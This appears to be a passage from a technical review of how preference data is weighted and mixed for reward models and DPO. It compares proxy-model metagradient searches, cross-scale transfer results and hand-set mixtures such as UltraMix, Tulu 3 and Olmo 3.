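These results are for chatbots that the search had not used. Using soft ranks as the training loss gave by far the worst correlation. One likely reason is that a batch of 128 pairs contains only a few responses from each chatbot, which makes each chatbot's average score very noisy. But soft ranks worked better than the Bradley-Terry loss as a target for the weights.

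The improvement persisted when the researchers repeated the comparison with nine different groups of held-out chatbots. The median correlation was 0.83 with equal weights, 0.88 with weights chosen for the Bradley-Terry loss and 0.95 with weights chosen for ranking. These results are stronger evidence than the single split in the table, and correlation, unlike the STEM losses, doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

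The embedding rule did nearly as well as separate weights. Driss and colleagues learned it from 50,000 pairs, used it to weight the full set of 92,000, and trained a new reward model once with those fixed weights. Its rank correlation was 0.915, compared with 0.648 for equal weights and 0.925 for a search over separate weights. Rules learned from 10,000 or 25,000 pairs gave smaller gains.

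## Weights learned on a 0.5B reward model and used at up to 7B

A metagradient search takes many times as much compute as training the same model once, so running one on a large reward model is rarely practical. Driss and colleagues therefore tested whether weights learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model also help larger ones. This appears to be the only published test of cross-scale transfer for reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

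### The experiment

Driss and colleagues searched for weights that would lower the loss on the STEM target set, using 45,000 Arena votes and 5,000 STEM pairs as training data. The proxy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, trained for ten passes over the data, each divided into ten segments of about 39 steps. They learned both a separate weight for each pair and the embedding rule, which computes a weight from the text. They then froze the weights and used them to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for a single pass, which requires no metagradients.

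Both kinds of weights gave a lower STEM test loss than equal weights at every size. The paper plots the losses without listing their values, so it is hard to tell how large the gain was at 7 billion parameters or whether it shrank as the models grew.

The appendix has three further tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In one, separate weights for each pair transferred on the STEM target. The other two used the Expert target, one with human votes and the other with Gemini's labels, but Driss and colleagues give only their loss curves, without numerical results or discussion.

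### Pairs the search had never seen

In a second test, Driss and colleagues applied the rule learned on the 50,000 pairs to the full set of 155,577 human votes. The search had not used about 71% of these votes. The rule again beat equal weights at every model size tested.

The new votes came from the same Arena collections as the old ones, and the 45,000 were a random sample, so the test shows that the rule works on more data of the same kind. It doesn't show whether the rule would work if a developer added a new source with different prompts or judges.

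This second test also reduces the compute needed for the search. By the usual estimate, one pass through the same pairs takes 14 times as much compute with 7 billion parameters as with 0.5 billion. If a metagradient takes three to five times as much compute as training, ten passes of the search take as much as 30 to 50 ordinary training passes of the small model. That is two to four times the compute of the 7-billion-parameter run on 50,000 pairs, but roughly the same as the run on the full set. Searching with the larger model would take 14 times as much compute as searching with the small one.

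Driss and colleagues suggest a similar step from a 7-billion-parameter proxy to a 70-billion-parameter main model. They did not test it.

### How far the result goes

The weights learned on the 0.5B model beat a baseline on the larger models, which suggests that the gains transfer. But nobody ran a search at 7B, so weights learned directly on that model might do only slightly better, or much better. A search at 1.5B would take about three times the compute of the original search and would give a first estimate of the difference.

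Equal weights are also a weak baseline. The 5,000 STEM pairs are the same kind of data as the target set, but they make up only 10% of the first training set and about 3% of the second, if they were kept in it. A developer who wanted a reward model for science and coding would try raising that share by hand.

Averaging the learned weights within each source would give a mixture that could serve as a better baseline. For example, if the STEM pairs averaged 1.8 and the human votes 0.9, the STEM source would hold $5{,}000 \times 1.8 = 9{,}000$ of a total weight of 49,500, or 18%. Training the 7-billion-parameter model with every pair set to its source's average would show how much of the gain comes from the mixture and how much from weighting pairs differently within a source. Driss and colleagues report neither the source averages nor such a run.

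All four models belong to one family, which probably makes transfer easier, given the differences between families that Pan, Zhang and colleagues found. The published learning rate is also the same for every size, $2 \times 10^{-6}$. As in pretraining, weights may transfer less well if the developer tunes the larger model's settings separately.

### Why reward models may be easier to search with

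Pretraining proxies start with random parameters, and very small ones never learn much of what the main model will learn. A reward model starts from a pretrained language model that has already learned much about language, mathematics and code. Training on preference data mainly determines which of this knowledge it uses to score a response. Even a 0.5-billion-parameter proxy can therefore give useful information about the data.

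Training is also short. In the first test, the proxy and the main models each made one pass over the same 50,000 pairs, which took about 390 steps. Pretraining mixtures often change with scale because the main run uses far more data than the proxy and repeats its small sources. Neither happens when both models train once on the same data. The run on the full set was a somewhat harder test because it had over three times as many steps.

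Much of what makes a pair valuable does not depend on the model. At any model size, a bot's vote is bad training data and a coding pair suits a coding target. But a pair's weight also reflects whether the proxy could learn from it, so weights learned on a small model can be wrong for a larger one.

### Preferences that only larger models learn

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of responses from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The preferred response in each pair was the one with more net votes. The researchers then measured the models' Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets of three types.

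| Type of test | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting planted errors and off-topic answers | Improves with more data | Improves | Improves |
| Telling correct answers from incorrect ones | No improvement on any of six sets | Improves slightly on two sets, worsens on harder ones | Improves on all six |
| Matching the preferences of people or GPT-4 | No steady improvement | No steady improvement | No steady improvement |

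In the middle row, more StackExchange data made the 7-billion-parameter model worse on graduate-level science questions with known answers but made the 72-billion-parameter model better. If the target set contained such questions, a proxy search with the smaller model would therefore lower the weight of a source that the larger one could use. Wang, Lin and colleagues chose StackExchange over Reddit and Quora by training 7-billion-parameter models on 800,000 pairs from each, and they did not check whether the ranking holds at other sizes.

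Their models also relied too much on length and formatting, and the smaller ones did so more. Early in training, accuracy was 82% on pairs where the longer response was preferred and 57% on the others. A search using a small proxy might therefore raise the weight of pairs where the shorter response is preferred, which would correct a fault that is weaker in a larger model.

Small reward models can still learn a lot about correctness from suitable data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models of several sizes on the same 26 million pairs, selected with the help of human checks and language models. The table shows accuracy for the versions built on Qwen3.

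| Test | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct against incorrect answers | 68.3% | 70.5% | 74.7% | 75.1% |
| Votes by Arena users | 65.3% | 67.6% | 69.5% | 70.6% |
| Mathematics | 71.6% | 72.7% | 73.2% | 77.0% |
| Factual accuracy | 58.2% | 65.8% | 77.3% | 79.8% |
| Better answer also has the more polished style | 90.3% | 93.0% | 92.1% | 91.9% |
| Worse answer has the more polished style | 54.8% | 59.7% | 67.9% | 70.1% |

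The smallest model recognises correct answers clearly better than chance on a benchmark that supplied most of the correctness tests in *WorldPM*. The results in *WorldPM* probably differ because its models learned from forum votes, which reflect correctness only indirectly. The benefit of size varies a lot between skills. Going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters added 22 points on factual accuracy but only about 5 each on mathematics and Arena votes. A small proxy is therefore more likely to undervalue a source that improves factual accuracy than one that improves mathematics.

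### A proxy too weak to learn from checked pairs

An invented example shows how a weak proxy can distort a mixture. A developer has a chat source and a source of mathematics pairs with labels that a program has checked. The target set is half chat and half checked mathematics. If chat has weight $\alpha$, both models have a chat loss of $0.3 + 0.3e^{-2\alpha}$. Their loss on mathematics is

$$0.693 - g\big(1 - e^{-2(1-\alpha)}\big)$$

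where $g$ sets how much a model can learn from the checked pairs. The main model has $g = 0.3$. The proxy has $g = 0.03$, so it hardly improves on guessing, no matter how many checked pairs it sees. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives the best chat weight:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\log\frac{0.3}{g}$$

This is 0.5 for the main model and 1.08 for the proxy. Because 1.08 is above the maximum, the search gives chat all the weight.

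| Chat weight | Proxy's average loss | Main model's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.542 | 0.457 |
| 0.8 (natural weights) | 0.522 | 0.477 |
| 1.0 | 0.517 | 0.517 |

The proxy ranks the three mixtures in the reverse of their order on the main model. The mixture that does best on the proxy leaves out the checked pairs and does worse on the main model than the natural weights, even though nothing is wrong with the labels or the target set.

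In a less extreme case, a proxy with $g = 0.1$ would choose a chat weight of 0.77, which gives the main model a loss of 0.474. That is better than the natural weights but captures only about a sixth of the possible gain. A successful transfer, like that of Driss and colleagues, therefore doesn't rule out that the proxy missed most of what the main model could gain.

Their proxy was stronger than the one with $g = 0.03$. In the earlier experiment on the full human data, weighting brought its STEM loss well below that of guessing. Separate weights for each pair also limit the damage, because a pair with a metagradient of zero keeps its starting weight, whereas a mixture search may drop the whole source.

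### Evidence from difficult pairs

Experiments with DPO support the argument about proxy capability. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) ranked preference pairs by difficulty, measured as the loss of models that had not trained on those pairs. They then trained Qwen2.5 models on the pairs from easy to hard. Performance peaked after the easiest 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model and after the easiest 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model. The next 17% of pairs after the 64% mark therefore lowered the smaller model's performance but improved the larger one's.

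Label errors don't seem to be the main reason hard pairs reduce performance. When Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, performance still fell. They also found that four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters learned test pairs in much the same order. A small model can therefore be used to identify hard pairs, but the difficulty limit it gives is too low for a larger model. The percentages are uncertain because they come from the peaks of fitted curves and a reward model judged the responses.

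Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues report a similar pattern for explicit reward models in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* They measured difficulty with a reward model they treated as always right, so label noise could not affect the comparison. Training on easier pairs gave better results, particularly with smaller base models. A low weight for a hard pair may also reflect the training method more than the pair. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found that hard pairs made ordinary DPO worse, but argues that they can still provide a useful signal if training handles them properly.

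The best counter-evidence comes from pretraining. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models on ten datasets and compared the losses of small proxies with those of 760-million-parameter models. The losses of 57-million-parameter proxies, trained with 1/175 of the compute, usually tracked those of the large models closely across datasets. This held even on two tests where the proxies' answers were no better than guesses. The smallest proxies, with 40 million parameters, were less reliable on two question-answering tests.

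This is less reassuring for reward models than for language models. A language model's loss can help compare datasets even when the model cannot choose the right answer, because it may still predict the words of that answer better after training on one dataset than on another. A reward model that cannot tell which response is correct usually has a Bradley-Terry loss of about 0.693 or higher, and differences in loss between sources then mostly reflect noise or side effects such as a preference for long answers.

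Khaddaj and colleagues also studied single examples in image recognition, using small networks to estimate how each training image affects a large network's predictions. On the ImageNet dataset, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was weak to begin with, and fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the small network was 1,000 times smaller.

### How small and large reward models rank sources

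Searching for mixture weights on a small model assumes that the sources that are better for it are also better for a large model. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) provide data on this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, a study of how well a large reward model learns from a small one's labels. For comparison, they also trained models of both sizes on the original labels of six datasets, one at a time, and tested each model on the other datasets of the same kind.

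The table shows accuracy for the three helpfulness datasets, averaged over three runs.

| Tested on | Trained on | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | HelpSteer3 | 63.9% | 73.5% | 67.4% | 71.9% |
| UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful | 65.5% | 71.5% | 68.6% | 75.2% |
| HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | 64.5% | 71.3% | 67.2% | 69.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | 64.3% | 67.8% | 61.6% | 65.4% |
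| Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback | 62.1% | 64.7% | 62.1% | 63.0% |
| Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3 | 53.0% | 61.0% | 59.4% | 58.4% |

When tested on UltraFeedback, the small Llama model did better after training on Anthropic Helpful, while the large one did better after training on HelpSteer3. In the table's other five comparisons, the same training source was better for both sizes. This was also true in all six comparisons from the three harmlessness datasets, so the better source was the same for small and large models in 11 of 12 cases.

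The one reversal might be partly due to chance. The gaps were 1.6 and 2.0 points on 1,728 test pairs. If the two models disagree on a quarter of the pairs, each gap has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

This is encouraging for developers who want to rank whole sources with a small model. But each model was trained on a single dataset, a corner of the probability simplex, and many of the gaps were large. Good mixtures lie much closer together, so their order can change more easily. The benefit of size also depended on the model family. On the UltraFeedback test, going to 8 billion parameters with Llama helped models trained on HelpSteer3 more than those trained on Anthropic Helpful, but the reverse was true with Qwen3. A scale correction derived from one family may therefore fail on another.

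The main experiment by Le and colleagues suggests that the choice of source dataset matters more than the size of the labelling model. Large models trained on a small model's labels and tested on an unfamiliar dataset were on average 6.37 points less accurate than large models trained directly on that dataset. The difference between the datasets accounted for 5.22 of those points, and the small model's labels for 1.15. Data weights transfer less from a small model than labels do, because every pair keeps its original label. Errors in the weights may therefore do less harm, though the study does not test this.

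### Held-out loss and training against the reward

Driss and colleagues measured loss on held-out pairs, but developers use reward models to choose responses or train language models. Performance on pairs seems to be a fair guide to how well a reward model chooses between a few responses. Le and colleagues trained reward models with three methods on each of three datasets and had them pick the best of four responses. On every dataset, methods with higher pairwise accuracy also picked the best response more often.

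Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes training language models of four sizes against the same reward model, which reasons in writing before it judges. The 8-billion-parameter model reached the highest quality, but its quality peaked around step 130 and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter model peaked around step 320, and the two smaller models peaked near the end of training. A reward model with a lower held-out loss could still have mistakes that a capable language model quickly learns to exploit.

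*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a set-up that could test learned weights more directly. A 70B reward model labels the preference data, reward models with 0.6B to 4B parameters train on those labels, and the 70B model then scores the responses that the smaller models favour. A similar test for the transfer experiment would train two 7B reward models, one with the weights from the 0.5B search and one without, and optimise responses against each. A separate, stronger judge could then score the responses to check whether the lower loss leads to better ones.

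## UltraMix and preference mixtures set by hand

Developers of open models still choose preference mixtures by judgement and a limited number of test runs. A search is worth its compute only if it finds a better mixture than they do, but none of the preference searches described so far, including AutoMixAlign, was compared with a mixture chosen this way.

### The rules behind UltraMix

In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues built a DPO mixture called UltraMix by applying fixed rules to five public datasets. TuluDPO and ORPO are general collections, while UltraFeedback and HelpSteer focus on helpfulness. Code-Preference-Pairs pairs each working program with a version that has deliberately inserted bugs.

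Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct labelled the task, difficulty and quality of every prompt. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, FsfairX, scored both responses. In every dataset except the code one, it agreed with the recorded preference on only 70–80% of pairs. The researchers then selected pairs in five steps:

1. Keep a pair if its prompt is of good or excellent quality and harder than "very easy", and if the preferred response has the higher reward score.
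2. In each dataset, drop pairs whose preferred response scores in the lowest quarter. In the code dataset, keep only the top fifth.
3. Remove repeated prompts, which leaves 170,000 pairs.
4. Add 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs in which the preferred response has the higher score.
5. Add 3,000 high-scoring pairs on reasoning and information seeking, even if the prompt is only of average quality.

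The final 190,000 pairs are 30% fewer than TuluDPO contains. The pooled shares and the proportions kept in this table are approximate.

| Source | Pairs available | Share if pooled | Share of UltraMix | Proportion kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 272,898 | 62% | 81.1% | 56% |
| UltraFeedback | About 60,000 | 14% | 4.4% | 14% |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | About 55,000 | 12% | 7.3% | 25% |
| ORPO | 44,218 | 10% | 5.5% | 23% |
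| HelpSteer | 10,681 | 2% | 1.7% | 31% |

Nobody chose these shares directly. UltraFeedback's share is low partly because TuluDPO contains many of the same prompts and the mixture keeps only one copy of each. UltraFeedback made up 15% of the 170,000-pair version, and the later steps only add pairs, so the final version probably kept different copies of the shared prompts than that version did.

### Results on eight models

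Djuhera and colleagues trained eight models on each dataset and averaged each model's scores on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, mathematics and code. For every model, TuluDPO was the best single dataset, and UltraMix scored higher than TuluDPO.

| Model | Before DPO | TuluDPO | UltraMix | Gain over TuluDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.09 | 53.96 | 56.04 | 2.08 |
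| Qwen-2.5-7B | 56.55 | 59.56 | 62.05 | 2.49 |
| Apertus-8B | 44.90 | 47.66 | 49.60 | 1.94 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 45.04 | 48.27 | 50.02 | 1.75 |
| SmolLM-3-3B | 46.61 | 50.87 | 52.04 | 1.17 |
| Instella-3B | 43.53 | 45.59 | 46.88 | 1.29 |
| SmolLM-2-1.7B | 34.04 | 35.31 | 36.57 | 1.26 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 33.29 | 37.63 | 38.74 | 1.11 |

The researchers based the rules partly on benchmark results, though. The 170,000-pair version did worse than TuluDPO on coding and instruction following, so they added pairs to correct this and then reported results on the same 14 benchmarks. They developed the rules on the Llama and Qwen models, so the results on the other six models show how well the rules carry over to new models, but not to new benchmarks. They also tried only a few thresholds and don't report how much results vary by chance between training runs.

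The smaller dataset reduces the compute for the Llama run from 10.4 × 10¹⁸ to 7.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. But labelling the data took far more compute than this saves. Even at only 200 tokens per pair, processing the roughly 440,000 pairs with the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 12 × 10¹⁸ operations. The labels are public, so other developers can reuse them for free.

### Filtering pairs and weighting sources

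Filtering selects the pairs that are good enough to train on, while source weights set each dataset's share of the training. A filter can remove a mislabelled pair from a good source, which a source weight cannot do. But a quality filter cannot limit good code pairs when the mixture already has plenty. UltraMix had to add a stricter cutoff for code, which effectively acts as a source weight.

Filtering also changes the mixture weights as a side effect. If source $i$ has $N_i$ pairs and a share $r_i$ of them passes the filter, its new weight is

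$$\alpha_i = \frac{r_i N_i}{\sum_j r_j N_j}$$

Suppose half of 100,000 chat pairs and 90% of 20,000 science pairs pass. Science then rises from 17% to 26% of the mixture. That may or may not be a good share, and a developer can still adjust it afterwards.

The researchers did not try other source shares for the filtered pairs, but their ablations suggest that both decisions matter.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
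|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO, unfiltered | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| TuluDPO, reward filter only | 54.94 | 60.48 |
| Five-dataset mixture, reward filter only | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| Five-dataset mixture, prompt-quality filter only | 53.29 | 58.18 |
| UltraMix, all rules | 56.04 | 62.05 |

Removing TuluDPO pairs whose preference labels disagree with the reward model's scores achieves 37–47% of UltraMix's gain without adding data from other datasets. When filtered only by reward, the five-dataset mixture scores about 3 points lower than TuluDPO. If both runs used the same reward rule, that gap comes from the choice of sources.

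This filter is risky for training a reward model. It keeps the pairs that an existing reward model already ranks the same way as the label, so the new model gets few examples that would correct the old one's mistakes. The training data for FsfairX also included HH-RLHF and SHP, the two noisiest datasets in the estimates by Pan, Yang and colleagues. UltraMix's benchmarks test generated answers, so they don't show whether the mixture would produce a good reward model.

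### Do the rules transfer between model sizes?

The rules do not depend on the model being trained, so the eight results also test transfer between models. The gain over TuluDPO carried over from the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models used for development to models with as few as 1 billion parameters. A proxy search needs transfer in the opposite direction, from small models to large ones, but these results cover several model families, whereas Driss and colleagues tested only Qwen2.5.

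The three versions of UltraMix also ranked in the same order for all eight models, with the largest first. This is encouraging, but agreement was more likely than it would be for arbitrary mixtures because each version was mostly an enlargement of the previous one.

The 170,000-pair version beat TuluDPO by 0.2 to 0.9 points on all four larger models but lost to it by 0.5 on SmolLM-2-1.7B and 0.3 on SmolLM-3-3B. A developer who had tested it on only one of the two smaller models would have rejected it. The differences are small enough that chance could explain some of them.

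### Tulu 3

TuluDPO is itself essentially a mixture set by hand. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, built it for the 8-billion-parameter model in *Tulu 3* (2024). For most pairs, several models answered the prompt and GPT-4o rated the answers, so the sources differed mainly in their prompts. This removes much of the variation in label noise that makes weighting difficult.

Ai2 started with prompts from the earlier supervised fine-tuning stage, then tested adding other sources, mostly on the 8-billion-parameter model. The report lists 14 of the mixtures it tried. The final mixtures either include a source whole or leave it out, so Ai2 did not tune the weights beyond that choice.

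| Source | Pairs | Share at 8B | Share at 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning prompts, answers from other models | 96,911 | 35.7% | 29.0% |
| Prompts with added formatting or length constraints | 65,530 | 24.1% | 19.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 41,635 | 15.3% | 12.5% |
| Instruction-following prompts written for invented personas | 19,890 | 7.3% | None |
| Fine-tuning prompts, one answer from Tulu itself | 19,444 | 7.2% | 5.8% |
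| WildChat conversations already used in fine-tuning | 17,207 | 6.3% | 5.1% |
| WildChat prompts that contain constraints | 10,792 | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| WildChat conversations not used before | 82,783 | None | 24.8% |

The ingredients of the 8B mixture match the second-best entry in the list, which averaged 61.99. The best entry left out the persona prompts and averaged 62.27. Ai2 accepted the slightly lower average because the persona prompts improved instruction following. An automatic search would select the same mixture only if the developer had built that preference into the target.

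Ai2 used a different mixture for the 70B model. It contains both the used and the unused WildChat conversations, although adding the unused ones had lowered the average at 8B. The value of UltraFeedback also seems to depend on model size. Ai2's best mixture beat UltraFeedback alone by 1.8 points at 8B and by 3.3 at 70B. The gap may be wider at 70B because most of UltraFeedback's answers came from models weaker than the 70B one.

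The learning rate mattered too. Ai2 trained the 70B model on an earlier mixture and on the final one, with these average scores:

| Learning rate | Earlier mixture | Final mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 72.74 | 71.14 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.17 | 74.35 |

At the higher rate, Ai2 would have kept the earlier mixture. Wang, Wu and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in pretraining, and Ai2's result is a rare example from preference data.

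### Olmo 3

For *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 set the pretraining mixture with an automatic search that used 30-million-parameter proxy models, but set the preference mixture by hand. A proxy of that size can train on a single GPU, as Chen and colleagues describe, but it is probably too small for preference data. *Tulu 3* did not use an automatic search for preference data either, and it had no pretraining mixture to choose because it started from Meta's Llama 3.1.

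Ai2 began with 100,000 pairs drawn almost evenly from its pool of prompts. It then trained models on 50,000 baseline pairs plus 50,000 from a single domain to see what each domain contributed. Its researchers used these results to design nine mixtures, which did better than even sampling. They also varied the dataset's size, because training on more preference data was not always better.

These experiments were for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning. Testing mixtures on the reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, would have taken much more compute, so Ai2 tried only the three best mixtures there and kept the best one. Ai2 was transferring results between models that respond differently, rather than between models of different sizes. The final mixture has 200,000 prompts from 21 sources, which contribute between 927 and 40,701 prompts each.

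For the reasoning model, Ai2 also used no judge. Qwen 3 32B wrote every preferred response, and the far weaker Qwen 3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. Ai2 labelled every source this way, so the mixture mainly determines which subjects the model trains on.

### When hand-setting is enough

Automated search adds little when there are only two or three sources. Even the automatic method of Chen and colleagues drops its regression and searches directly when only two domains need new weights. The runs also take relatively little compute. DPO on the 8B Tulu model took 80 GPU-hours, so 14 runs would take 1,120 GPU-hours, slightly less than the 1,216 for one run of the 70B model.

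Testing by hand can also give clear reasons for a decision, but it doesn't always. Ai2 made persona datasets for mathematics, coding and instruction following, then dropped the mathematics and coding sets because they did not improve the scores they targeted. In contrast, *OLMoE* (2024), a report on an earlier language model, describes adding Reddit and another dataset to the pretraining mixture without consistent gains. The researchers had no strong intuition why, and suggested a more automatic approach might be desirable.

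The number of combinations is a bigger problem. *Tulu 3* lists 14 mixtures drawn from ten ingredients, which allow 1,023 combinations even if each ingredient is either used in full or left out. The 21 sources in *Olmo 3* allow about two million. By the rule that Chen and colleagues found for pretraining, a regression over 21 sources would need about 66 small runs, and it could also set each source's share. The 70B results also suggest that a new base model or learning rate may require repeating the search.

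A person comparing a few averages can easily overlook noise. Two of the 14 Tulu mixtures have the same listed ingredients but average 62.27 and 61.25. Unless the list omits a difference between them, repeating a run can move the average by a full point, while all 14 averages span only 1.7 points. For Olmo 3, Ai2 measured how much scores vary when the same model is tested several times. The standard deviation was 0.2 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but 0.9 on IFEval and 1.2 on AlpacaEval. With nine equally good mixtures, this noise alone would put the best IFEval score about 1.3 points above the average.
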